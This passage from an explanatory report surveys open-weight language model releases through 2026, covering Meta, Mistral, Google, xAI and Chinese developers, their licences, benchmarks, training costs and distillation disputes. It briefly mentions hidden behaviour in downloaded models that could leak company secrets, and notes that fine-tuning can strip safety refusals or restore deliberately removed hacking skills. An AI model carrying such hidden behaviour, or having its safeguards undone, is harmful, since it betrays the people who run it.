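Meta kept improving its closed models in the meantime. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the company would not say whether it would publish the weights. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Customers can use Muse Wonder through the API and Muse Code, and Muse Code subscribers can also use Muse Wonder Full. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed the two models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open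 weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after the Muse Wonder launch and nine weeks after the promise in August. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, so each token takes about a tenth of the arithmetic that Llama 3.1 405B needs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up 816 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, which fits in the computers' combined memory, but they would not fit at sixteen bits.

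Because the model came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and scored lower, some observers suspected that safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2, and the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms this. He estimated that, if so, the safety training lowered its score by only about one point on a combined benchmark index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

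Meta added this training because a downloaded model runs without the protections of a hosted service, so any refusal has to come from the model itself. Meta still recommends that anyone building a product add their own filters. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework, though it had not yet published the full evaluation. These results apply only to the weights as released, and Meta directs users to software for fine-tuning the model in its announcement.

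By Meta's published scores, Muse Spark Open was well ahead of other American open-weight models of the time. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of work tasks, about twice the score of the next American model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Chinese open-weight models were better at coding. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 85 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. On MCP-Atlas, where a model must choose among 220 software tools, Muse Spark Open beat every competitor Meta listed.

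### What the Muse licence requires

For the larger model, Meta wrote a new custom licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms" instead of using Apache 2.0. Developers can adapt the model and include it in their own software for free, but companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement. Riley and Lambert describe this limit differently. Riley says it applies to a company that sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month across a company's entire business, which is twelve times higher, and does not limit the rule to hosting companies. But he explains such clauses as a way for model developers to get a share of what hosts earn from their models, so both accounts suggest that hosting companies are the main target.

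Either limit affects many more businesses than Llama's 700-million-user clause, which did not restrict ordinary cloud companies. The new clause covers mid-sized companies whose business is running other developers' models, which makes sense now that Meta sells access to the same family of models through its own API.

Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Meta had a similar rule for Llama, and Lambert says almost nobody obeys such rules. The licence also bans military and critical-infrastructure uses, which is enough to disqualify it as open source.

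Lambert adds that the conditions extend to derivatives and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train other models. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier. Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence, and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. But he thinks the licence was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

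### Publishing the second-best model

In the roughly 18 months between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026, Meta stopped publishing its main models, then began again with an older version. Anyone could download Meta's best language model in July 2024, but by October 2026 Muse Spark 1.3 and both Muse Wonder models were better than the one it published.

Safety may explain part of this, since Meta trained the open version further before releasing it. But safety does not easily explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, then four months later was willing to promise the weights of an improved version. Competition and sales fit the dates better. Meta closed its models as it started to catch up and charge for access, and the model it then published, Muse Spark Open, was weaker than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that publishing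 a model gives away little when others have something as good. That was still true of Muse Spark Open, but not of Muse Wonder, which had no open-weight equal.

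## Mistral, Google and xAI: publishing some models and keeping others

By October 2026 Meta was publishing one model and selling access to better ones. Mistral, Google and xAI had combined open and closed releases for longer. Mistral, a French start-up, at first gave away its smaller models and charged for its best ones. Google publishes small models under the name Gemma and keeps its flagship, Gemini, closed. Elon Musk's xAI has published large models some time after launching them.

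### Mistral's first models

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and the other two had worked on LLaMA at Meta. On 27 September they released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0. According to Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), the model took three months to build and beat every open model of up to 13 billion parameters on standard English and coding tests. It also scored above 60% on MMLU. In 2021 the smallest model to do that was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters.

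Mistral argued for open weights much as Zuckerberg would in 2024, and added that companies could set their own rules on content. It also wanted to build "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly". In the same announcement, Mistral said it would earn money by hosting models for customers and by selling them proprietary models, with weights and source code, to run on their own servers. So it planned from the start to keep some of its models from the public.

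### Charging for the best models

Mistral launched its first flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model on 26 February 2024. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models that anyone could use through an API. Customers could use it through Mistral's servers or Microsoft's cloud, and those with very sensitive data could arrange to run the weights themselves. Such arrangements can lead to leaks. A month earlier, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed that an employee of an early customer had put an older Mistral model online.

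Mistral then began to publish weights without allowing free commercial use. In May 2024 it released Codestral, a programming model, under a licence for research and other non-commercial use. Mistral AI (2024) explained that other companies were building "high-margin products" on its models, and that this did not always help Mistral pay for its own research.

Large 2, released on 24 July 2024, had similar terms. Anyone could download it, but commercial users had to pay for the API or ask Mistral for a licence, which it could refuse at its "sole discretion". The same rule covered derivatives and the model's outputs. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, noted that Large 2 was less open than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the day before and nearly any company could use for free.

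The model was good enough to be worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* gives it 126 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 120 for the first Mistral Large, 128 for GPT-4o and 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In May 2025 Mistral went back to a fully closed release with Medium 3. It charged $0.40 per million tokens of input and $2 per million of output, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. In *Medium is the new large*, Willison (2025) found the deployment terms more interesting than the price, because customers could run the closed model on their own machines with as few as four graphics chips.

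| Model | Released | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion (12.9 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 140.6 billion (39.1 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |
| Codestral | May 2024 | 22.2 billion | Non-commercial licence |
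| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Research licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion (49 billion active) | Custom licence |

Size explains only part of this. Mixtral 8x22B had more parameters than Large 2, yet Mistral gave it away. Mistral AI's *Model weights*, a 2025 list of the company's licences, also puts the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 8B under the research licence. Mistral seems to have decided mostly by what customers would pay for, which includes good small models as well as flagships.

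### Large 3 and Large 4

On 2 December 2025 Mistral published its flagship model, Large 3, under a permissive licence, both as a base model and in a version tuned to follow instructions. This was the first time Mistral had released its flagship under such a licence. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes Large 3 as a mixture-of-experts model trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and reports that the model ranked sixth among open models on the voting site LMArena.

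Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, welcomed a large European model but accused Mistral of "open-washing" for calling the model open source while keeping the training data secret. The complaint about the label is fair, and it applies equally to Mistral 7B and nearly every other model in the table.

Mistral did not use Apache 2.0 for all its large models. A week later, it published Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter programming model, under its *Modified MIT License* (2025), which gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

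Mistral then released Large 4 in two stages. It opened an API preview on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, security companies and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral also continued training the model, and published the improved weights on 29 October.

The new licence divides users by line of business instead of revenue. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4* that anyone may use, change and pass on the model, including commercially, unless they or an affiliate sell "model as a service". This term means giving customers access to a model through an API or hosted service, with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. Companies that sell this need a licence from Mistral for any commercial use. A bank with billions in revenue can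 therefore use Large 4 for free, while a small hosting start-up cannot. Cornelißen adds that the boundary is unclear for products that let customers write almost any prompt.

This fits the way Mistral earns money. It charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4 through its own API, and a host that had not paid for the training could easily undercut those prices. Mistral also sells computing capacity and helps companies train customised models. Free copies may help it sell both, since a company that has built its software around Large 4 is a likely customer.

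Mistral also has a more specific argument for publishing than it had in 2023. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry most about losing access to a closed model. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Stock said nobody can cut off access once the weights are public.

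Stock also warned against Chinese open-weight models, which he said might face export controls or contain hidden behaviour that leaks a company's secrets. The first warning is hard to reconcile with his own argument, because new export controls could keep a company from getting the next Chinese model but not from running the one it already has. Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern, but it is a reason to test any downloaded model, including a French one.

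### How good is Large 4?

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* calls the model the best open-weight model for coding. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 40% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, 21% for Kimi K3 and 6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. This test is a much harder successor to the one on which Kimi K3 had scored 85. A one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is too small to show that Large 4 is better, and Cornelißen reports that Moonshot AI was about to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%.

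Across a wider range of tasks, Large 4 did worse. It scored 26 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 32 each for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 58 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Mistral's published flagship was well behind the models other companies sold. The release was still a considerable achievement for a company whose training cluster, Stock said, was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

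### Gemma beside Gemini

Google withheld the weights of PaLM in 2022 and later those of its successor, Gemini. On 21 February 2024 it released the weights of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, built with the research and technology behind Gemini. Gemma 7B scored 64.3% on MMLU, while Gemini Ultra, then the largest Gemini model, scored 83.7% with the same number of worked examples in the prompt.

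The Gemma models have grown, but the largest can still fit on one good graphics card. The largest version had 27 billion parameters in both June 2024 and March 2025, and Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has up to 31 billion. At four bits per parameter, the 31-billion model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes. Alibaba has published models many times this size, though it keeps its Qwen3-Max closed.

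Google reports results on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for both families:

| Date of the Gemma release | Largest Gemma | Leading Gemini at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B: 42.4% | Gemini 2.0 Pro: 64.7% |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B: 84.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.3% |

The gap between Gemma's and Gemini's scores fell from 22 points to 10, but this overstates the change because Gemini had little room left to improve. Gemma 3 gave 1.6 times as many wrong answers as Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Gemma 4 gave almost three times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the rise in both families' scores probably came from training the models to reason at length before answering.

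Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released two weeks after Gemma 3, scored 84.0%. On this test, Google's best published model in April 2026 was about as good as its best closed model a year earlier. A model of 31 billion parameters has less room to store facts, so it is likely to be further behind on tasks that depend on remembering many of them.

### Why Google changed Gemma's licence

Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms of use. The terms allowed commercial use but included a list of prohibited uses, which Google could change later. Google also reserved the right to restrict any use it believed broke the terms. Developers had to pass these conditions on with any derivative, including a separate model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma.

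For a company building a product on earlier Gemma models, the main problem was having to accept terms that might change after the product was on sale. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, whose terms cannot change in this way.

Google presented the change as a response to feedback from developers. Competition probably gave it more reason to act on that feedback. By then Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI all offered models of similar size under Apache 2.0, so a developer who disliked Google's terms could easily choose another model. Google also gave up little, because it earns money from Gemini and its cloud business, and the old restrictions were hard to enforce.

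Gemma 4 has no list of banned uses, so the main protection left in a downloaded copy is its training to refuse harmful requests. When Mistral tested several models on requests for help with cyberattacks, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 refused 84%, compared with 97% for Mistral's own Large 4 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral had an interest in the result, and fine-tuning could change these refusal rates.

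### Grok-1 and Grok 2.5

Musk helped found OpenAI and sued it on 29 February 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its promise to develop AI openly. On 17 March, xAI published the weights of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. The model has 314 billion parameters, about a quarter of them active for each token. xAI released the version from the end of initial training in October 2023, without the further training that had made it a chatbot.

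xAI had launched the Grok chatbot in early November 2023, so the delay was about four and a half months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) gives Grok-1 as an example of xAI publishing a model after newer versions have settled in. In fact xAI did not announce Grok-1.5 until 28 March, eleven days after it published Grok-1. The lawsuit explains the timing better than any policy of releasing old models.

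xAI took much longer to publish its next set of weights. It introduced Grok 2 in August 2024 and replaced it with Grok 3 in February 2025. On 23 August 2025, Musk announced that the weights of Grok 2.5, which he called "our best model last year", were on Hugging Face, where the files are named Grok 2. This was just over a year after Grok 2 launched, and xAI had released two newer generations by then.

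The licence was also stricter. Tech Edition's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source as Grok 3 release nears* reports that users may run and modify the model but may not use it to train, create or improve other AI models. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the final weights as available, but not the training data or training code.

### Did Musk publish Grok 3?

When Musk released Grok 2.5, he wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. In early February 2026, around the end of that period, someone asked him on X whether xAI would still make Grok 3 open source, and he replied "Yes".

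Musk missed the deadline for open-sourcing Grok 3. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion from around July 2026, describes the model as still unpublished. This is weak evidence, but there is no record of a release. By July, Grok 3 was 17 months old, and the wait was already longer than for Grok 2.5.

xAI did publish other things in 2026. In January it released the code of the algorithm that recommends posts on X. In July it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that this came a day after an outcry over the tool, which had been uploading users's entire folders to xAI's cloud storage. People can check that code for similar faults, but it does not let them run any Grok model on their own computers.

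### What outsiders can do with each release

Gemma is the easiest of these models to use. A hospital or a small company can run the largest version on a single machine, fine-tune it on private records and sell the result under Apache 2.0. But Gemma is roughly a year behind Gemini, and perhaps further behind on difficult work.

Mistral publishes the same Large 4 model that it sells, but few outsiders can run it. Cornelißen reports that the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the compressed version needs four B200 or B300 chips. Most users will therefore need someone to host the model, and hosting is the only business for which Mistral requires a separate licence. A large bank or a government can avoid depending on Mistral by buying the chips. Smaller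 companies will mostly have to choose among hosts licensed by Mistral, so for them Large 4 is in practice closer to a closed model.

Grok 2.5 is almost as demanding, with about 500 gigabytes of files that need eight large graphics chips. It was also out of date when xAI released it. xAI had reported a GPQA score of 56% for Grok 2, while DeepSeek R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, scored 71.5%. Few companies would have had a reason to build a product on Grok 2.5. The release is more useful to researchers, who can now directly study Grok 2, a commercial chatbot that had a large audience on X.

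## DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai: Chinese developers take the lead in open weights

Grok 2.5 looked old in August 2025 largely because DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had published a much stronger model that January. Before that release, the best-known open-weight models had come from Meta and Mistral. By the end of July 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Baidu had also published large models, and the best of them outperformed Meta's Llama 4.

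### DeepSeek V3 and its $5.6 million training run

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 the company published V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

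or about a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Even so, V3 matched Llama on MMLU and scored 59.1% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with Llama's 51.1%.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The company saved computing time by doing much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers and by doing calculations while data moved between chips.

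That figure covers only the final training run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries, and because it is based on a rental price, it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. Buying 2,048 such chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

Within those limits, the number is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of this size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. V3 was cheap for its quality, but it followed the same scaling laws as other models. Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire budgets. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its next model, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

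### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's next model, R1, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024 but kept its weights and training method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method on 20 January 2025.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained a version called R1-Zero from V3's base model. For each mathematics or programming question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program then checked each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution, and gave it a reward r. The training made an answer more or less likely according to its "advantage":

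A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work. But the answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with several thousand readable examples, repeated the reward training, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reward training. Guo and colleagues put the total cost at $294,000, again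 assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding the cost of V3.

### R1 beside o1

Guo and colleagues published these scores:

| Test | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
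| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but scored somewhat lower in science and far lower on obscure facts. DeepSeek used OpenAI's own figures for o1 because its researchers had difficulty using the o1 API from mainland China, so small differences may come from how each company ran the tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

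R1's licence was also unusually permissive. DeepSeek had released V3's weights under a custom licence that banned certain uses, but it released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to use its outputs to train other models. The updated V3, released in March 2025, was also under MIT. Outsiders soon used this freedom. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), for example, describes building new "Chimera" models by combining the weights of several DeepSeek models.

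R1 is too large for most people to run, so DeepSeek also published six smaller models distilled from it, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples. The version with 7 billion parameters fits on a gaming graphics card and scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a far larger closed model without this kind of reasoning.

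### Alibaba's many sizes of Qwen

DeepSeek could choose among so many Qwen models because Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, publishes them in almost every size. It released seven sizes of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and eight of Qwen3 in April 2025, from 0.6 to 235 billion. A developer can test an idea on a laptop and then move to a larger model that works the same way. Alibaba released most of the Qwen2.5 models and all eight of these Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 license.

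Alibaba does not publish the weights of its best model. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, and offered it only through its own app and API, as it had done with Qwen2.5-Max in January. Google also keeps its best model closed, but the largest Qwen3 model Alibaba published in April 2025 had almost nine times as many parameters as the largest Gemma model at the time.

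At the conference where Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, chief executive Eddie Wu said the company wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away to phone makers and earns money from the services people use on it. Alibaba similarly earns money from Qwen through its cloud business, the largest in China, which rents out computers to run the models and sells access to the closed ones.

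### Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Baidu's change of policy

R1's success changed what other Chinese companies did. Baidu had been the most prominent opponent of open weights, and its chief executive, Robin Li, said in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind. In February 2025 he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing a company's best models helps their adoption. On 30 June Baidu released ten versions of Ernie 4.5 under Apache 2.0, with up to 424 billion parameters. But it kept the next generation, Ernie 5.0, closed when it launched in November.

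Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded by Yang Zhilin, had built its Kimi chatbot on closed models. It lost ground to DeepSeek's free app in early 2025, and in July it published Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The licence was MIT with one added condition, and even large companies did not have to pay. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

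Later that month Z.ai, which had helped Tsinghua University train GLM-130B in 2022, released GLM-4.5 under the MIT license. According to Z.ai's *GLM-4.5* (2025), the model has 355 billion parameters, about half as many as R1 and a third as many as Kimi K2. It scored 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 15 points more than R1 had six months earlier. Z.ai ranked GLM-4.5 third among the models it compared on 12 tests of reasoning, coding and software tool use, but the exact rank means little because the company chose the tests.

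The table lists the main releases, including those from 2026.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters (active) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Custom licence |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 4.5, largest version | June 2025 | 424 billion (47 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
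| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | MIT with a naming rule |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen3-Max | Never | Over 1 trillion | Closed |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Custom licence |

### GLM-5 and the Kimi K3 licence

Z.ai published GLM-5 in February 2026. It was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, eight points more than its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) partly credits a method that DeepSeek had published a few months earlier. Normally a model compares each token with every token before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek's method picks out the tokens likely to matter and skips the rest, and Z.ai found that this cut the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long inputs. Z.ai had benefited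 directly from DeepSeek's openness, as DeepSeek had from Alibaba's.

Moonshot built a much larger model, Kimi K3. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company launched it on 16 July 2026, promised to release the weights by 27 July, and met that deadline. For those eleven days, only Moonshot could sell access to the model.

It also replaced K2's licence with stricter terms. According to the technology newsletter Interconnected, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell K3 as a cloud service. The newsletter calls this threshold "comically low", since it covers nearly every cloud company that resells models. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, released three months later, has a similar rule. As with Mistral's Large 4, few outsiders have the hardware to run K3 themselves, so most will use it through a host that has an agreement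 with Moonshot.

K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that it scored 55 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison knew of no earlier open-weight model that had come so close to the frontier. K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Moonshot again sold access before releasing the weights, which were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

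Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately made it worse at hacking. K3 had scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch. Anyone with the weights can still try to restore the skills by fine-tuning.

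### Why Chinese developers publish

Liang Wenfeng explained DeepSeek's openness to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, six months before R1. He said that secrecy protects a fast-moving technology only briefly, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was its staff. He thought the company lost very little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract engineers, who like to see others build on their work. This recruiting argument is hard to test. The R1 paper by Guo and colleagues marks the names of authors who have since left DeepSeek, and none of the 18 core contributors has that mark. This fits Liang's argument, but good pay and sudden fame could also explain it.

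Alibaba's interest in selling cloud services explains its release decisions well, including the decision to keep Qwen3-Max closed, and the same interest probably mattered to Baidu. DeepSeek and Moonshot must have other reasons for publishing weights, because neither has a general cloud business.

Distrust of Chinese services gives all of them a reason to publish their weights. DeepSeek stores its app's data in China, which many foreign companies and governments will not accept, but with the weights they can run the model elsewhere. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, yet Microsoft had been offering R1 to its own cloud customers since January. R1 could not have reached American companies this way if it had been closed. But under the MIT licence DeepSeek earned nothing from Microsoft's sales, so gaining users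 this way does not directly fund its next model.

The chip shortage helps with that problem. US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and Liang said in the same interview that chips were a bigger obstacle than money. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new API payments for almost three weeks because it lacked servers. Moonshot had similar trouble after releasing K2.5 in early 2026. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscriptions after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

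A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less when other people host its model. The K3 licence also lets Moonshot charge those hosts, so it can earn money from chips it does not own. This is the best single explanation for Moonshot's current policy, but it is not a complete one, since American companies have also run short of computing capacity and kept their models closed. Unlike Moonshot, though, they could spend tens of billions of dollars on more chips.

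The Chinese government has encouraged open models too. Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting with leading business people in February 2025, and in August the State Council called for support for open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan. This seems to have reinforced a choice companies had already made, since Alibaba published its first Qwen model in 2023 and R1 came out four weeks before the meeting. Despite state support, Alibaba and Baidu closed their largest models later that year.

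The developers' finances may have more influence on their license terms in the future. In 2025, when Moonshot had few paying customers, it asked only that its name be shown on screen. In 2026, after its annual revenue had passed $100 million, it asked for a share of hosting income. Its terms are likely to tighten further if revenue continues to grow.

### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

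American developers have suggested that these companies caught up by distilling American models, which means training on their outputs. Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with its models, which OpenAI's terms of use prohibit. Guo and colleagues reply that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They say that they did not deliberately add any such text in the last phase of the base model's training, and that DeepSeek's own models produced most of the examples later used to train R1.

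The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in June Anthropic accused people connected to Alibaba of an even larger operation. Six days after the launch of K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). On 8 September several US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning, and at the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI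 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

China rejected the claim about K3 and said its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). After the September warning, the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The two replies are a little at odds, since the second defends the practice that the first seems to deny. Independent researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also had doubts. They pointed out that the White House had offered no evidence, and some credited K3's new technical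 ideas.

Some distillation probably took place. Anthropic can see its own logs and gave precise numbers, though it competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders cannot check those logs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured how much the distillation helped.

A small amount of good data can improve a model substantially. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into strong reasoners. Anthropic's figure of sixteen million exchanges is 20 times that number, though it is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training run. However, DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to copy, while closed developers usually hide or summarise theirs. Distillation also cannot account for the efficient designs that DeepSeek and Moonshot invented and published,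 which other developers can examine and reuse. It probably saved these companies time and money in the later stages of training but was not the main source of their models' abilities.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

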